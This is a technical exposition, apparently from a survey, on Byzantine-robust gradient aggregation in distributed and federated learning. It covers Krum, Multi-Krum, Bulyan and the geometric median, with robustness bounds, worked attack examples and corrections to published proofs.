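s = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε).

The parameters ε and δ set the strength of the privacy, and smaller values mean more of it. The noise has the same strength in every coordinate, so its total variance is d · s², which grows with the size of the model. The condition for Krum becomes

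η · √(dσ² + ds²) < ‖g‖.

The true gradient can't be longer than C, so even with no sampling noise, the batch size must exceed η · √(8d · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. With n = 20, f = 6, a model of one million parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 280,000 examples per worker in every round. More generally, Guerraoui and colleagues state that Krum's batch size must grow at least in proportion to √(nd).

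One experiment tested the conflict between privacy noise and resilience to Byzantine workers on a model with only 69 parameters, using the tightest-group rule with 11 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. Batches of 10 were enough for ordinary training and batches of 50 were enough with either privacy noise or attackers, but training with both needed batches of 500.

Their second paper, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, proves that with any privacy noise, no rule can meet the original condition at every point, because the noise remains when the gradient vanishes. In experiments, Guerraoui and colleagues trained a network of 79,510 parameters with 15 workers, 3 or 6 of them Byzantine, and included Krum among the rules. Some runs reached reasonable accuracy even though they violated the relaxed condition.

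In other runs, with six attackers, the strongest privacy setting and the more damaging of two attacks, accuracy stayed below 60 percent even at a batch size of 1,500. The same network reached about 84 percent without attackers or privacy noise. The paper suggests that training can succeed outside the condition because known attacks are weaker than the worst case the theory covers. If so, a stronger attack could still make training fail.

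### Measuring the rule by itself

The 2017 condition combines how well the rule estimates the honest average with whether that estimate is good enough for training. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) separates the two by requiring the rule's error to be at most a fixed multiple of the largest distance between any two honest vectors. A rule can satisfy this criterion whatever the distribution of the gradients.

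Allouah and colleagues replaced the largest distance with the variance, which a single unusual honest worker affects less. Let S be any set of n − f workers and V̄_S the average of their vectors. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if

‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄_S‖² ≤ κ · v_S, where v_S = (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖Vᵢ − V̄_S‖²,

for all possible vectors and all choices of S. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server does not know which workers are honest. Bareilles and colleagues sharpened the definition by taking κ to be the smallest number that works. Each rule then has exactly one κ for given n and f, and a proof usually supplies an upper or a lower bound on it.

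No rule can achieve κ = 0 if f is at least 1. The proof by Allouah and colleagues needs only zeros and ones. Let n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1:

1. The honest workers may be exactly those that sent 0. Their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0.
2. The honest workers may instead include everyone who sent 1, along with n − 2f of those who sent 0. Their mean is f/(n − f), and the rule still returns 0, because it receives the same vectors.
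3. The squared error in the second case is f²/(n − f)², and the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the first by the second gives f/(n − 2f).

Every aggregation rule has κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). This lower bound is 0.125 for n = 100 and f = 10, and 0.75 for n = 20 and f = 6. It grows quickly as f approaches n/2.

### How large κ is for Krum

The published bounds concern the version of Krum that counts a vector's n − f nearest vectors, including itself. Divide its score by n − f, so that it becomes a mean squared distance, and call the winning vector W. The upper bound then takes three steps:

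1. An honest vector's mean squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors is at most its mean squared distance to the n − f vectors in S. Averaged over S, the latter is exactly 2v_S. W has the lowest score of all, so its score is at most 2v_S.
2. W's neighbourhood and S each contain n − f of the n vectors, so they have at least n − 2f in common.
3. For every vector Vⱼ that they share, and any number a > 0, ‖W − V̄_S‖² ≤ (1 + a)‖W − Vⱼ‖² + (1 + 1/a)‖Vⱼ − V̄_S‖².

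Now average step 3 over the shared vectors. The squared distances from W to its whole neighbourhood add up to at most (n − f) · 2v_S, and the sum over the shared part can't be larger. With at least n − 2f shared vectors, their mean is at most 2v_S · (n − f)/(n − 2f). The same reasoning limits the last term to v_S · (n − f)/(n − 2f). Together they give

κ ≤ [2(1 + a) + 1 + 1/a] · (n − f)/(n − 2f).

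In 2023 Allouah and colleagues in effect used a = 1, which makes the bracket 6. Bareilles and colleagues minimised it in 2026. The best choice is a = 1/√2, and the bracket becomes (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83. For n = 100 and f = 10, the bound moved from 6.75 to 6.56. (Chen and colleagues follow the same steps for runs where f differs from the actual fault count.)

The more informative result from 2026 is a lower bound specific to Krum. Bareilles and colleagues split the vectors into two clusters of nearly equal size. For n = 100 and f = 10, 49 workers send 1 and 51 send 0, including all ten Byzantine workers. The honest workers therefore send 49 ones and 41 zeros, and their mean is 0.544. Because more workers send 0 than 1, the vectors at 0 have lower scores, and Krum returns 0. The squared error is 0.296 and the honest variance is 0.248, so their ratio gives κ ≥ 1.20.

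In general, this construction gives (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n and (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for odd n. Allouah and colleagues had already used a similar arrangement to show that κ ≥ 1 when n − f is even. The attackers need no outliers, since they send only values that honest workers also send. No received vector is near the mean, as in the earlier example of workers holding +1 and −1. The plain average of all 100 values would be 0.49.

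The true κ for these settings lies between 1.20 and 6.56. Any set of vectors gives a lower bound on κ, and the construction does not always give the highest one. With n = 7 and f = 2, the construction gives a lower bound of 1.5, while the earlier attack, in which both Byzantine workers sent 5, gives 2.72. In that attack, Krum returned 5 where the honest mean was 10, so the squared error was 25 against a variance of 9.2. The upper bound for n = 7 and f = 2 is 9.71.

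### Using κ in place of η

The two guarantees are connected. If honest gradients are independent draws with mean g, the average of all the honest gradients also has mean g. A rule with coefficient κ stays within a mean squared distance of κ · dσ² of that average, so its expected output is within √κ · √d · σ of g. It therefore meets condition (i) whenever

√κ · √d · σ < ‖g‖.

This is the 2017 condition with √κ in place of η. It also closes the gap in the 2017 proof, because it uses the average of all honest workers instead of a neighbourhood that depends on the draw.

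The original Krum counts one neighbour fewer than the version above. Its neighbourhood then shares at least n − 2f − 1 vectors with S, and the same three steps give κ ≤ (1 + √2)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f − 1). This is finite even for n = 2f + 2, a case that the 2017 proof could not handle. For f of at least 1 and the values of n that the 2017 theorem allows, the new factor is always smaller than η:

| n | f | η (2017) | Upper bound on √κ, original Krum | How many times smaller the batch can be |
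|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7.35 | 3.82 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 6 | 14.4 | 3.41 | 18 |
| 100 | 10 | 20.8 | 2.58 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 115 | 3.21 | 1,290 |

The factor no longer grows with the number of workers when the proportion of attackers stays the same. In the seven-worker example, batches 1.34 times larger now satisfy the condition, whereas the 2017 factor, η, required batches five times larger. With 20 workers and f = 6, the noise may reach 29 percent of the gradient's length instead of 7 percent. An operator checking a run therefore has no reason to use η.

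The condition still fails near a minimum, because it compares noise with a gradient that shrinks toward zero. But the inequality that defines κ holds in every round, however small the true gradient is. It bounds the error of the actual output, whereas the 2017 guarantee concerns only averages over the draws. It also does not require honest workers to draw from the same data.

This last point matters most in federated learning, where the 2017 theorem does not apply at all. Allouah and colleagues analyse workers that compute exact gradients on their own, differing datasets. Let ζ² be a limit, valid at all parameters, on the mean squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their average. After T rounds, the server keeps the model whose aggregated gradient was shortest. With a suitable constant learning rate, that model satisfies

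‖∇Q‖² ≤ 4κζ² + 4L · (Q(x₀) − Q*)/T,

where Q is the honest workers' average loss, Q* is its lowest possible value, x₀ is the starting point and L limits how quickly the gradients change. The second term disappears with enough rounds. If all honest workers hold the same data, ζ² is zero and training reaches a point where the gradient vanishes.

When workers hold different data, the first term remains. For n = 100, f = 10 and κ at its upper bound of 6.56, it is about 26ζ². If ζ² = 4, the guarantee allows training to stop where the gradient's length is still about 10, and neither larger batches nor more rounds reduce that figure. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error is unavoidable, since every algorithm's worst-case squared gradient is at least proportional to (f/n) · ζ². But that limit goes to zero as the share of Byzantine workers shrinks to zero, and Krum's κ does not. With f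 = 1 and n = 1,001, the two-cluster construction still gives κ ≥ 1, so allowing for one attacker among a thousand workers reduces Krum's accuracy nearly as much as allowing for a hundred.

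## Choosing how many gradients to average: Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Multi-Krum averages the m gradients with the lowest Krum scores, whereas Krum keeps only one. If those gradients are honest and their errors are independent, the average has 1/m of the variance of a single gradient, so averaging 16 of them cuts the standard deviation to a quarter. A larger m removes more noise, but the average can then include more Byzantine vectors.

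El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging more gradients when there are no attackers. They trained a 431,080-parameter network to classify pictures of clothing, with 11 workers, f = 2 and batch sizes from 5 to 50. Multi-Krum, which averaged seven gradients per step, was almost as accurate as plain averaging. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value in each coordinate and so keeps the equivalent of one gradient, was noticeably less accurate.

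### Two forms of Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues first described the idea in 2017 as repeated selection. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and runs Krum again on the remaining vectors with the same f. It continues until it has m winners and then averages them. They require n − m > 2f + 2, so that every run has enough vectors. (The last run still has n − m + 1 vectors, so the condition is stricter by one than it needs to be.)

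The condition rules out the seven-worker example with f = 2, and ignoring it can let the server select an attacker's vector. Suppose the honest workers send 5, 9, 10, 12 and 14, both attackers send −1,000, and the server wants to select three vectors. The first run selects 12 and the second selects 9. The third run has only five vectors left, so it scores each one by its distance to just 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 neighbour. The attackers' vectors are identical, so their distance is zero and the run selects one of them. The average of the three selected vectors is about −326.

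Blanchard and colleagues mention the alternative of computing the scores once, instead of m times, and averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. "Multi-Krum" now usually refers to this one-pass form. Against the attackers at −1,000, it selects 12, 10 and 9 and returns 10.33, because all seven vectors take part in the scoring.

The next table applies the one-pass form to the two attacks from the earlier example, where the honest mean is 10.

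| m | Output when attackers send −10 and −110 | Output when both attackers send 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Krum) | 12 | 5 |
| 3 = n − f − 2 | 10.33 | 5 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 6.75 |
| 5 = n − f | 10 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 6.67 | 7.67 |
| 7 (plain average) | −10 | 8.57 |

Against the distant attackers, averaging three gradients gives a better result than using one, and averaging five gives the honest mean exactly. With m = 6, the server has to include −10, because only five workers are honest. An m above n − f is never safe, because if f workers are Byzantine, the average must include at least one of their gradients, whatever they send.

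Averaging helps less against attackers who imitate an honest worker. The three workers at 5 have the lowest scores, so Multi-Krum selects only them when m = 3 and does no better than Krum. When m = 5, they are still three of the five workers selected, and the plain average is still closer to 10 than Multi-Krum's result.

*Krum / Multi-Krum*, a documentation page of the Krum software library, lists n − f − 2 as the default value of m. The library also has a function that calculates the share of selected gradients that came from attackers in a simulated attack. In the table's row for m = 3, that share is zero for the first attack and two thirds for the second.

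### A disputed proof

Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for repeated selection only. In the sketch, each winner satisfies the 2017 guarantee for the number of vectors present in its run, so the average of the winners satisfies it too. This assumes that n is large enough for the factor η to fall as the server removes vectors, which can fail in small systems. With f = 6, η rises from 14.4 for 20 vectors to 19.8 for 16, the number left for a fifth run. The sketch also treats the gradients left after each run as fresh independent draws, although the earlier runs used the gradients' values to choose which to remove. The preprint left the proof for the one-pass form as an open problem.

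*Supplementary proofs* (2019), a technical report that accompanies the AggregaThor training system, claims to solve this problem for every m up to n − f − 2. It aims to prove weak Byzantine resilience, meaning that the parameters converge with probability one to a point where the gradient is zero. Like the 2017 theorem, it argues through (α, f)-Byzantine resilience and needs the same noise condition.

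The report correctly starts from the fact that if the expected value of each selected vector lies within some distance of the true gradient, so does the expected value of their average. It therefore examines only the selected vector with the worst score. It then reuses a step from the 2017 proof that requires a selected Byzantine vector to score no higher than any honest worker's vector. That holds for Krum's winner but may not hold for the vector in m-th place. In the seven-worker example with m = 3, the vector in third place is 9, with a score of 26, while 12 has a score of 17.

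The report also gives two versions of η. The fraction inside η² has the denominator m in the statement of the result but n − 2f − 2 at the end of the derivation. For n = 20, f = 6 and m = 12, η is 10.9 in the statement and 14.4 in the derivation. When El-Mhamdi and colleagues later repeated the proof, they warned that the vector in question is now the worst of the m and not the winner, but they kept the faulty inequality.

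The step has a simple repair. Suppose m is at most n − f and a Byzantine vector takes one of the m places. At most n − f − 1 honest vectors can then have a place, so at least one honest worker is left out, and its score is no lower than the Byzantine vector's. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* used this argument in 2022, in an appendix. It proves that the error of one-pass Multi-Krum is at most λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors, where

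λ = (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · min{1, (n − m)/(n − f)}.

For n = 100 and f = 10, Multi-Krum's λ is 2.06 when m = 1 and 0.229 when m = n − f = 90. The same paper gives a λ of 0.222 for the rule that searches for the tightest group of n − f vectors, and shows that no rule can get below 0.111. By this measure, Multi-Krum with m = 90 is almost as good as the search, which takes far too long to run.

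Bareilles and colleagues say their ICLR 2026 paper gives the first theoretical guarantee for Multi-Krum, a proof that the rule is robust in the sense that its robustness coefficient κ is finite. The 2022 result already implies that κ is finite, because the squared distance between two honest vectors is at most 2(n − f) times the honest variance. So κ is at most 2(n − f)λ², which is 9.4 for n = 100, f = 10 and m = 90.

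The 2026 paper adds a direct bound on κ, and for these settings that bound is 2.62. Its claim to be first is therefore correct for direct analysis of κ, but not for robustness in general. The 2019 report's proof does not establish its conclusion about the expected direction of the output, but the conclusion still holds because any bound on κ implies it.

The 2022 and 2026 proofs both use scores computed over n − f − 1 other vectors. Repeating the 2026 argument with the original count of n − f − 2 raises the bound only from 2.62 to 2.63.

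### How κ depends on m

The upper bound of Bareilles and colleagues for one-pass Multi-Krum, with m at most n − f, is

κ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · min{(1 + √2)², (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)²}.

Theorem 1 in the preprint mistakenly prints this inequality as a lower bound, but the surrounding text and the proof establish an upper bound.

The first term in the braces does not depend on m. The squared error of an average is at most the average squared error of its members, so the three steps that bound Krum's error also apply to Multi-Krum. This shows that the guarantee never gets worse as m grows, but it does not reflect any benefit from averaging. The second term comes from splitting the selected vectors into those inside the honest group S and those outside it. At most f of them lie outside S, and each has weight 1/m, so their influence shrinks as m grows.

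| m (n = 100, f = 10) | Lower bound on κ | Upper bound on κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 6.56 |
| 50 | 0.125 | 4.95 |
| 80 | 0.125 | 2.97 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 2.62 |

As m increases, the upper bound stays flat at first and then falls. Bareilles and colleagues show that the fall begins near m = 0.17n when the share of Byzantine workers is negligible. It begins later for larger shares, at about m = 0.23n with 1 percent Byzantine workers and at m = 39 with 10 percent, as in the table. With n = 20 and f = 6, m can't go above 14. The bound stays flat until m = 12, and the total improvement is modest, from 10.2 to 7.8.

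The lower bound at m = n − f comes from an attack on a single coordinate. Of the 90 honest workers, 10 send −1 and 80 send 0, so the honest mean is −0.11. The 10 Byzantine workers send a value just below 1, which is slightly closer to the 80 zeros than −1 is, so their scores are slightly lower than those of the honest workers at −1. Multi-Krum therefore averages the 80 zeros with the 10 Byzantine values and returns about 0.11. The squared error is half the honest variance, which gives κ ≥ 0.5. In general, the bound is κ ≥ 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f.

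This attack replaces honest workers who hold unusual data with Byzantine workers on the opposite side. It has less effect when m is smaller. If the server averages at most 80 vectors, all of them are zero, and the lower bound that applies to every aggregation rule is only 0.125.

These bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum has a lower κ than Krum. The table's ranges for m = 1 and m = 90 overlap, as do the ranges for every other n and f, because Multi-Krum's upper bound always exceeds Krum's lower bound.

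A small change to the 2026 proof helps at m = n − f. The proof allows for the possibility that all the selected honest vectors deviate from the honest mean in the same direction. But the deviations within S add up to zero. The selected members of S can therefore deviate, in total, only as much as the members that were left out, and there are at most f of those. With this substitution the bound becomes

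κ ≤ f/(n − f) · (1 + (√(2(n − f)) + √f)/√(n − 2f))².

For n = 100 and f = 10, the new bound is 0.90, which is below the lowest possible value of Krum's coefficient. With one Byzantine worker among 1,001, the bound is about 0.006, whereas Krum's coefficient is at least 1. Multi-Krum thus removes the penalty that Krum incurs for guarding against even a single attacker in a large system. The comparison remains open for a small system with many attackers. For n = 20 and f = 6, the new bound is 6.0, while Krum's coefficient could be as low as 1.8.

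### Bulyan

Multi-Krum still averages whole vectors. The distance between two vectors combines their differences over all d coordinates, so an attacker can hide an error of order √d in one coordinate while the vector as a whole looks ordinary. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced Bulyan to defend against this attack.

Bulyan adds a second stage to an existing rule. With Krum as that rule, the server proceeds as follows:

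1. Run Krum on the received vectors, move the winner to a selection set, and repeat with the remaining vectors until the set holds θ = n − 2f of them.
2. For each coordinate separately, find the median of the θ selected values.
3. Keep the β = θ − 2f values closest to that median and average them.
4. Put the d averages together into one vector and use it for the update.

The first stage can also use the medoid or the geometric median. If the rule's output is not a received vector, the server selects the received vector closest to it.

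The smallest system in which Bulyan can withstand two Byzantine workers has n = 11, θ = 7 and β = 3. If the seven selected vectors have the values 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 40 and 40 in one coordinate, their average is 12.2, because Krum selected both attackers' vectors. Bulyan instead averages the three values closest to the median of 1.1, which are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and returns 1.0. In another coordinate it may keep values from a different set of three workers, so the output is generally not an average of any particular set of gradients.

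The second stage works whichever vectors Krum selected. At most f of the θ values in a coordinate are Byzantine, and θ is at least 2f + 3, so the median lies within the range of the honest values. The server then drops the 2f values farthest from the median, at least f of which are honest. Any Byzantine value it keeps is at least as close to the median as these honest values, so it can differ from the median by no more than the honest workers differ from one another in that coordinate.

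Assuming the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that, in every coordinate, the expected difference between Bulyan's output and any honest gradient is of the order of the noise in a single coordinate. In their proof, they make the slightly stronger claim that every value kept lies between two honest ones, which can be false. With seven workers and f = 1, suppose the five selected values are −1, 0, 0.1, 5 and 6, and −1 is Byzantine. The median is 0.1, so the server keeps −1, 0 and 0.1, even though −1 is below every honest value selected. The argument in the previous paragraph does not depend on the stronger claim.

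### Why Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so with 20 workers it tolerates at most four Byzantine ones, compared with eight for Krum. The condition ensures that the selection set has at least 2f + 3 members and that the server averages at least three values per coordinate.

El Mhamdi and colleagues say that every run of Krum in Bulyan has at least 2f + 3 vectors to choose from, which is not the case. The server selects n − 2f vectors one at a time, so the last run has only 2f + 1 vectors and the run before it has 2f + 2, however large n is. With 2f + 1 vectors, f identical Byzantine vectors have a score of zero. Bulyan's second stage still limits the harm in each coordinate, but the paper's argument that Bulyan inherits (α, f)-Byzantine resilience from Krum has a gap, because it assumes that every run meets Krum's conditions.

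Bulyan also gives up much of the noise reduction that Multi-Krum provides. With n = 20 and f = 4, it averages only four values per coordinate, while Multi-Krum can average 16 whole gradients.

### Multi-Bulyan

El-Mhamdi and colleagues combined Multi-Krum and Bulyan into Multi-Bulyan to recover some of that loss. In each run, the server stores both the gradient with the lowest Krum score and the average of the k − f − 2 lowest-scoring gradients, where k is the number still available. It removes only the lowest-scoring gradient before the next run. Multi-Bulyan makes θ = n − 2f − 2 runs, two fewer than Bulyan, so the last run still has 2f + 3 gradients.

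The server then takes the median of the stored winners in each coordinate. It keeps the β = θ − 2f values from the stored averages that are closest to that median and returns their mean. With n = 20 and f = 4, there are ten runs and the server keeps only two values per coordinate, but each is already an average of between 5 and 14 gradients.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use "strong Byzantine resilience" to mean the protection of every coordinate, and they derive it for Multi-Bulyan directly from the result for Bulyan. An important difference is that f Byzantine workers can affect at most f of the selected vectors in Bulyan, whereas in Multi-Bulyan a Byzantine vector that never wins a run stays available and can enter the average in every run.

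For example, let n = 7 and f = 1. Suppose that six honest workers send vectors with squared lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each non-zero only in a different coordinate. The Byzantine worker's vector is non-zero only in a seventh coordinate and has squared length 3.5. Because the vectors are at right angles to one another, shorter ones have lower scores. The Byzantine vector ranks fourth, third and second in the three successive runs, which average the four, three and two lowest-scoring vectors. It is therefore included in all three averages, although it never ranks first.

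In the seventh coordinate, the winners' median is 0 and the stored averages are 0.47, 0.62 and 0.94. Multi-Bulyan returns 0.47, although every honest worker sent 0 there. Bulyan would return 0, since at most one of its five selected values in that coordinate could differ from 0. An operator who needs protection in each coordinate therefore has a stronger reason to choose Bulyan than Multi-Bulyan, although Bulyan averages fewer gradients.

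## Using a geometric median instead

Krum and its relatives all decide which gradients to leave out. The geometric median leaves none out. It is the point z, anywhere in space, with the smallest total distance to the received gradients,

Σᵢ ‖z − Vᵢ‖.

A geometric median of a set of vectors is a point that minimizes the sum of its distances to them. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the average instead. For vectors with one coordinate, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With more coordinates, it is guaranteed to be unique unless all the vectors lie on a line.

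### Why a remote vector has little influence

When z moves a short way towards a vector V, the squared distance between them shrinks at a rate of 2‖z − V‖, so a vector a thousand times farther away has a thousand times the influence. The unsquared distance shrinks at a rate of 1, however far away V is. Each received vector therefore acts on z like a rope under exactly one unit of force, and the geometric median is the point where the forces cancel:

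Σᵢ (Vᵢ − z)/‖Vᵢ − z‖ = 0.

A received vector that coincides with z pulls in no direction, but it can hold z in place against a force of up to 1. A received vector is therefore itself the geometric median if the pulls of all the others sum to a force of magnitude at most 1.

This is why a minority cannot drag the geometric median arbitrarily far. Suppose all n − q honest gradients lie within a distance r of some centre, and z is at a larger distance R from that centre. Seen from z, every honest gradient lies within a narrow cone around the direction of the centre, so each one pulls z back towards the centre with a force of at least √(1 − r²/R²). The q Byzantine vectors can resist with a force of at most q. The forces can cancel only if (n − q) · √(1 − r²/R²) is at most q, which means

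R ≤ r · (n − q)/√(n(n − 2q)).

With two Byzantine workers among seven, the geometric median is at most 1.09 times as far from the centre as the outermost honest gradient. With six among 20 the factor is 1.11, and with nine among 20 it is 1.74. The factor becomes infinite at q = n/2, where the Byzantine and honest groups have equal weight.

The usual form of this result has a larger constant but also covers medians that a computer has found only approximately. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, state it as follows. If at least (1 − α)n of the n vectors lie within a distance r of some point, with α below 1/2, then the geometric median lies within C_α · r of that point, where

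C_α = 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

This follows from the triangle inequality. Each of the (1 − α)n nearby vectors is at most r from the centre and at least R − r from z, where R is the distance between the centre and z. Moving from the centre to z therefore adds at least R − 2r to the distance to each nearby vector, and subtracts at most R from the distance to each of the remaining αn vectors. Since z has the smallest total distance, the total decrease must be at least as large as the total increase, so αnR ≥ (1 − α)n(R − 2r). Solving for R gives the constant, which is 3.33 for two Byzantine workers among seven and 3.5 for six among 20.

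If z is only an approximate median, whose total distance may exceed the minimum by a fraction γ, the lemma adds a term of up to γ · maxᵢ‖Vᵢ‖/(1 − 2α). This term grows with the length of the longest received vector, so a loose stopping rule lets an attacker regain some influence by sending a very long one. Suppose that in the earlier example, with values 5, 9, 10, 12, 14, −10 and −110, we replace −110 with −1,000,000. The smallest total distance is now about a million, and a program that tolerates an excess of one part in ten thousand would accept any point from about −20 to 26. Chen, Su and Xu guard against this by first discarding overlong vectors and setting γ to 1/N, where N is the total number of training examples. An operator can also stop at a fixed absolute error instead of a relative one.

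### Weiszfeld's iteration

No formula gives the geometric median directly, but the balance of forces suggests a way to approach it. Solving the balance equation for the z in the numerators gives

z = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/‖Vᵢ − z‖.

The geometric median z is a weighted average of the vectors in which each vector's weight is one divided by its distance from z. The weights depend on z, which is unknown, so Weiszfeld's method, published in 1937, starts from a guess, computes the weights, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats.

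With the original seven values and a first guess of 0, 5 gets a weight of 1/5 = 0.2 and −110 gets a weight of 1/110, or about 0.009. The weighted average is 4.44. The next guesses are 5.64 and 6.05, and the eleventh is within 0.01 of the median, 9.

The starting point can matter a great deal. The average fails in this example, though it seems a natural choice. It equals exactly −10, and one attacker sent −10, so the distance is zero and the weight is undefined. The classical rule for this case is to stay put, so the program would return −10, which is what the attackers wanted. The average lands there because the two-worker attack described earlier always places it on one of the attackers' own vectors.

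Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, avoid the division by zero in their method, RFA, by replacing the distance in each weight with a small number ν whenever the distance falls below ν. They prove that this amounts to minimising a slightly smoothed total distance. In their experiments, ν is 10⁻⁶ and the server takes three steps, because the iteration usually gave a good solution within three to five.

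Smoothing keeps the weights finite, but the iteration can still be slow to move away from a received vector. If it starts at −10 in the example, the attacker's vector has a weight of a million and the first step covers only 0.000004. The distance from −10 then roughly quadruples at each step, so the guess would be −9.99994 after three steps and still near −9 after ten. The convergence bound that Pillutla and colleagues prove is consistent with this slow progress, since it becomes very weak when a guess lies close to a received vector.

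A server that sees all the vectors can detect the problem by adding up the unit pulls of the vectors that are not at z. A single vector at z can offset a net force of at most 1. At −10, five vectors pull upwards and one pulls downwards, for a net force of 4, so −10 is not the median and the server should move z upwards. At 9, three vectors pull each way and the net force is zero, so 9 is the median.

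RFA uses a small number of steps because it is also designed to keep each client's model private. In federated learning, cryptographic protocols can hide the individual models from the server and reveal only an average. Such a protocol can carry out a Weiszfeld step, because the step is a weighted average. The server sends its current guess to the clients, each client computes its own weight, and the protocol returns the weighted average. Krum would need a new protocol, because it uses the distances between individual vectors.

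But the server then has to trust every client to compute its weight correctly and to keep the same model throughout the round. Pillutla and colleagues therefore let clients upload any model but assume they take part in the averaging faithfully, which excludes fully Byzantine behaviour. Each client's weight also depends on how many examples it holds, so a client can increase its influence by overstating that number.

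"Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning" tests RFA on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on lines from 628 Shakespearean roles. In one attack, the corrupted clients reversed the sign of the averaged model. RFA converged, while plain averaging diverged in all but one run, where corrupted clients were rarely present. When the clients instead trained on corrupted data, RFA did better than averaging for the linear model and about the same for the two neural networks.

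### What the rules do with the presumed number of faults

The formula for the geometric median does not contain f, so the operator has no parameter to set. The bounds above hold as long as the actual number of attackers, q, is below n/2. Other rules use f to decide which vectors to leave out. The following table compares the rules on the two attacks from the earlier sections, in which the honest mean is 10.

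| Rule | Use of f | Attackers send −10 and −110 | Both attackers send 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | −10 | 8.57 |
| Geometric median | none | 9 | 9 |
| Medoid | none | 9 | 9 |
| Krum | sets the number of neighbours | 12 | 5 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | sets the neighbours and m | 10 | 7.4 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | averages the tightest n − f vectors | 10 | 6.8 |

When the two attackers copy the lowest honest value, 5, they mislead minimum-diameter averaging as well as Krum and Multi-Krum. Minimum-diameter averaging keeps the tight group of 5, 5, 5, 9 and 10 and leaves out 12 and 14. The median does not favor tight groups, and it stays between 9 and 12 whatever the attackers send.

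An example with one coordinate makes the geometric median look better than it does in a large model, though, where the honest gradients' errors are nearly at right angles to one another and nearly equal in length. Suppose 14 honest workers have such errors, each of length s, and six attackers all send the same remote vector, in a direction at right angles to those errors. The attackers' combined pull shifts the geometric median by about 0.46s from the honest average. Including the noise left in that average, its error is about 0.53s. Krum returns one honest gradient, whose error is s. Multi-Krum with m = 14 excludes the attackers and has an error of 0.27s. The geometric median gives a remote vector less weight, but the vector's pull doesn't weaken with distance, so every attacker shifts the result, even an obvious one.

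The attackers also choose the direction of that shift. If they point it against the true gradient, they can reverse the expected step wherever the gradient is shorter than 0.46s.

When all workers are honest and their errors have this regular shape, all the weights are equal and the geometric median is exactly the average. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) observed nearly this when training a small digit-recognition network with 20 honest workers. The geometric median and Multi-Krum performed like plain averaging, while Krum and the medoid converged most slowly. When six of the 20 workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 per coordinate, the geometric median still trained as if there were no attack. This attack is much milder than six workers pulling in the same direction, because the forces from random remote vectors largely cancel.

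The medoid minimises the same total distance but must be one of the received vectors. Some papers call it "GeoMed", but Xie and colleagues use that name for the true geometric median, so a reader has to check the definition. The triangle inequality limits the medoid's error too, although Xie and colleagues consider the medoid not Byzantine-resilient. The medoid's distance from any honest vector Vⱼ is at most 2(n − q)/(n − 2q) times the mean distance between Vⱼ and the honest vectors. Its main weakness, which it shares with Krum, is that it returns a single worker's gradient with all its noise.

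An operator who knows an upper limit on the number of faults can use it to reduce noise. Chen, Su and Xu divide the n workers into k equal batches, average the gradients within each batch, and take the geometric median of the k averages. Setting k = 1 gives the plain average, and k = n gives the plain geometric median. Each batch average has k/n of the variance of a single gradient. But one Byzantine worker can corrupt its batch's average, so f of them can corrupt f averages, and k must be greater than 2f.

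The paper recommends k = 2(1 + ε)f for a small fixed ε. This gives the best rate of growth in its error bound, but the constant can be very large when k is close to 2f. If all honest workers draw from the same data, applying the lemma to the batches bounds the root-mean-square error by

2(k − f)/(k − 2f) · √(k/n)

times the noise of a single gradient. With n = 20 and f = 2, this factor is 2.25 for the plain median (k = 20), 1.89 for ten batches and 3.0 for five. So five batches give a worse guarantee than no batches at all. The factor is smallest near k = 4.6f, and batching improves the guarantee most when attackers are few. With n = 1,000 and f = 10, it falls from 2.02 without batches to 0.60 with 50.

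Chen, Su and Xu proved that training with this rule converges when the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The distance to the best parameters shrinks by a constant factor per round until it is on the order of √(df/N). Without faults, the limit is on the order of √(d/N), so tolerating faults makes it √f times larger. They suspect this increase may not be necessary.

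Honest workers reuse the same data in every round, so over multiple rounds, Byzantine workers who know all the data can steer the parameters towards points where the honest gradients happen to be inaccurate. The proof therefore bounds the error in the honest gradients at all parameters simultaneously.

The same choice between the two rules appears outside gradient descent. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that use rewards to learn which recommendations to make. The paper uses the plain geometric median when the share of corrupted agents is unknown, and the median of batch averages when that share is known to be small. Its bound on the reward lost over T steps grows like T^(3/4) in the first case. In the second, the bound's growth falls towards √T as the share approaches zero, up to logarithmic factors.

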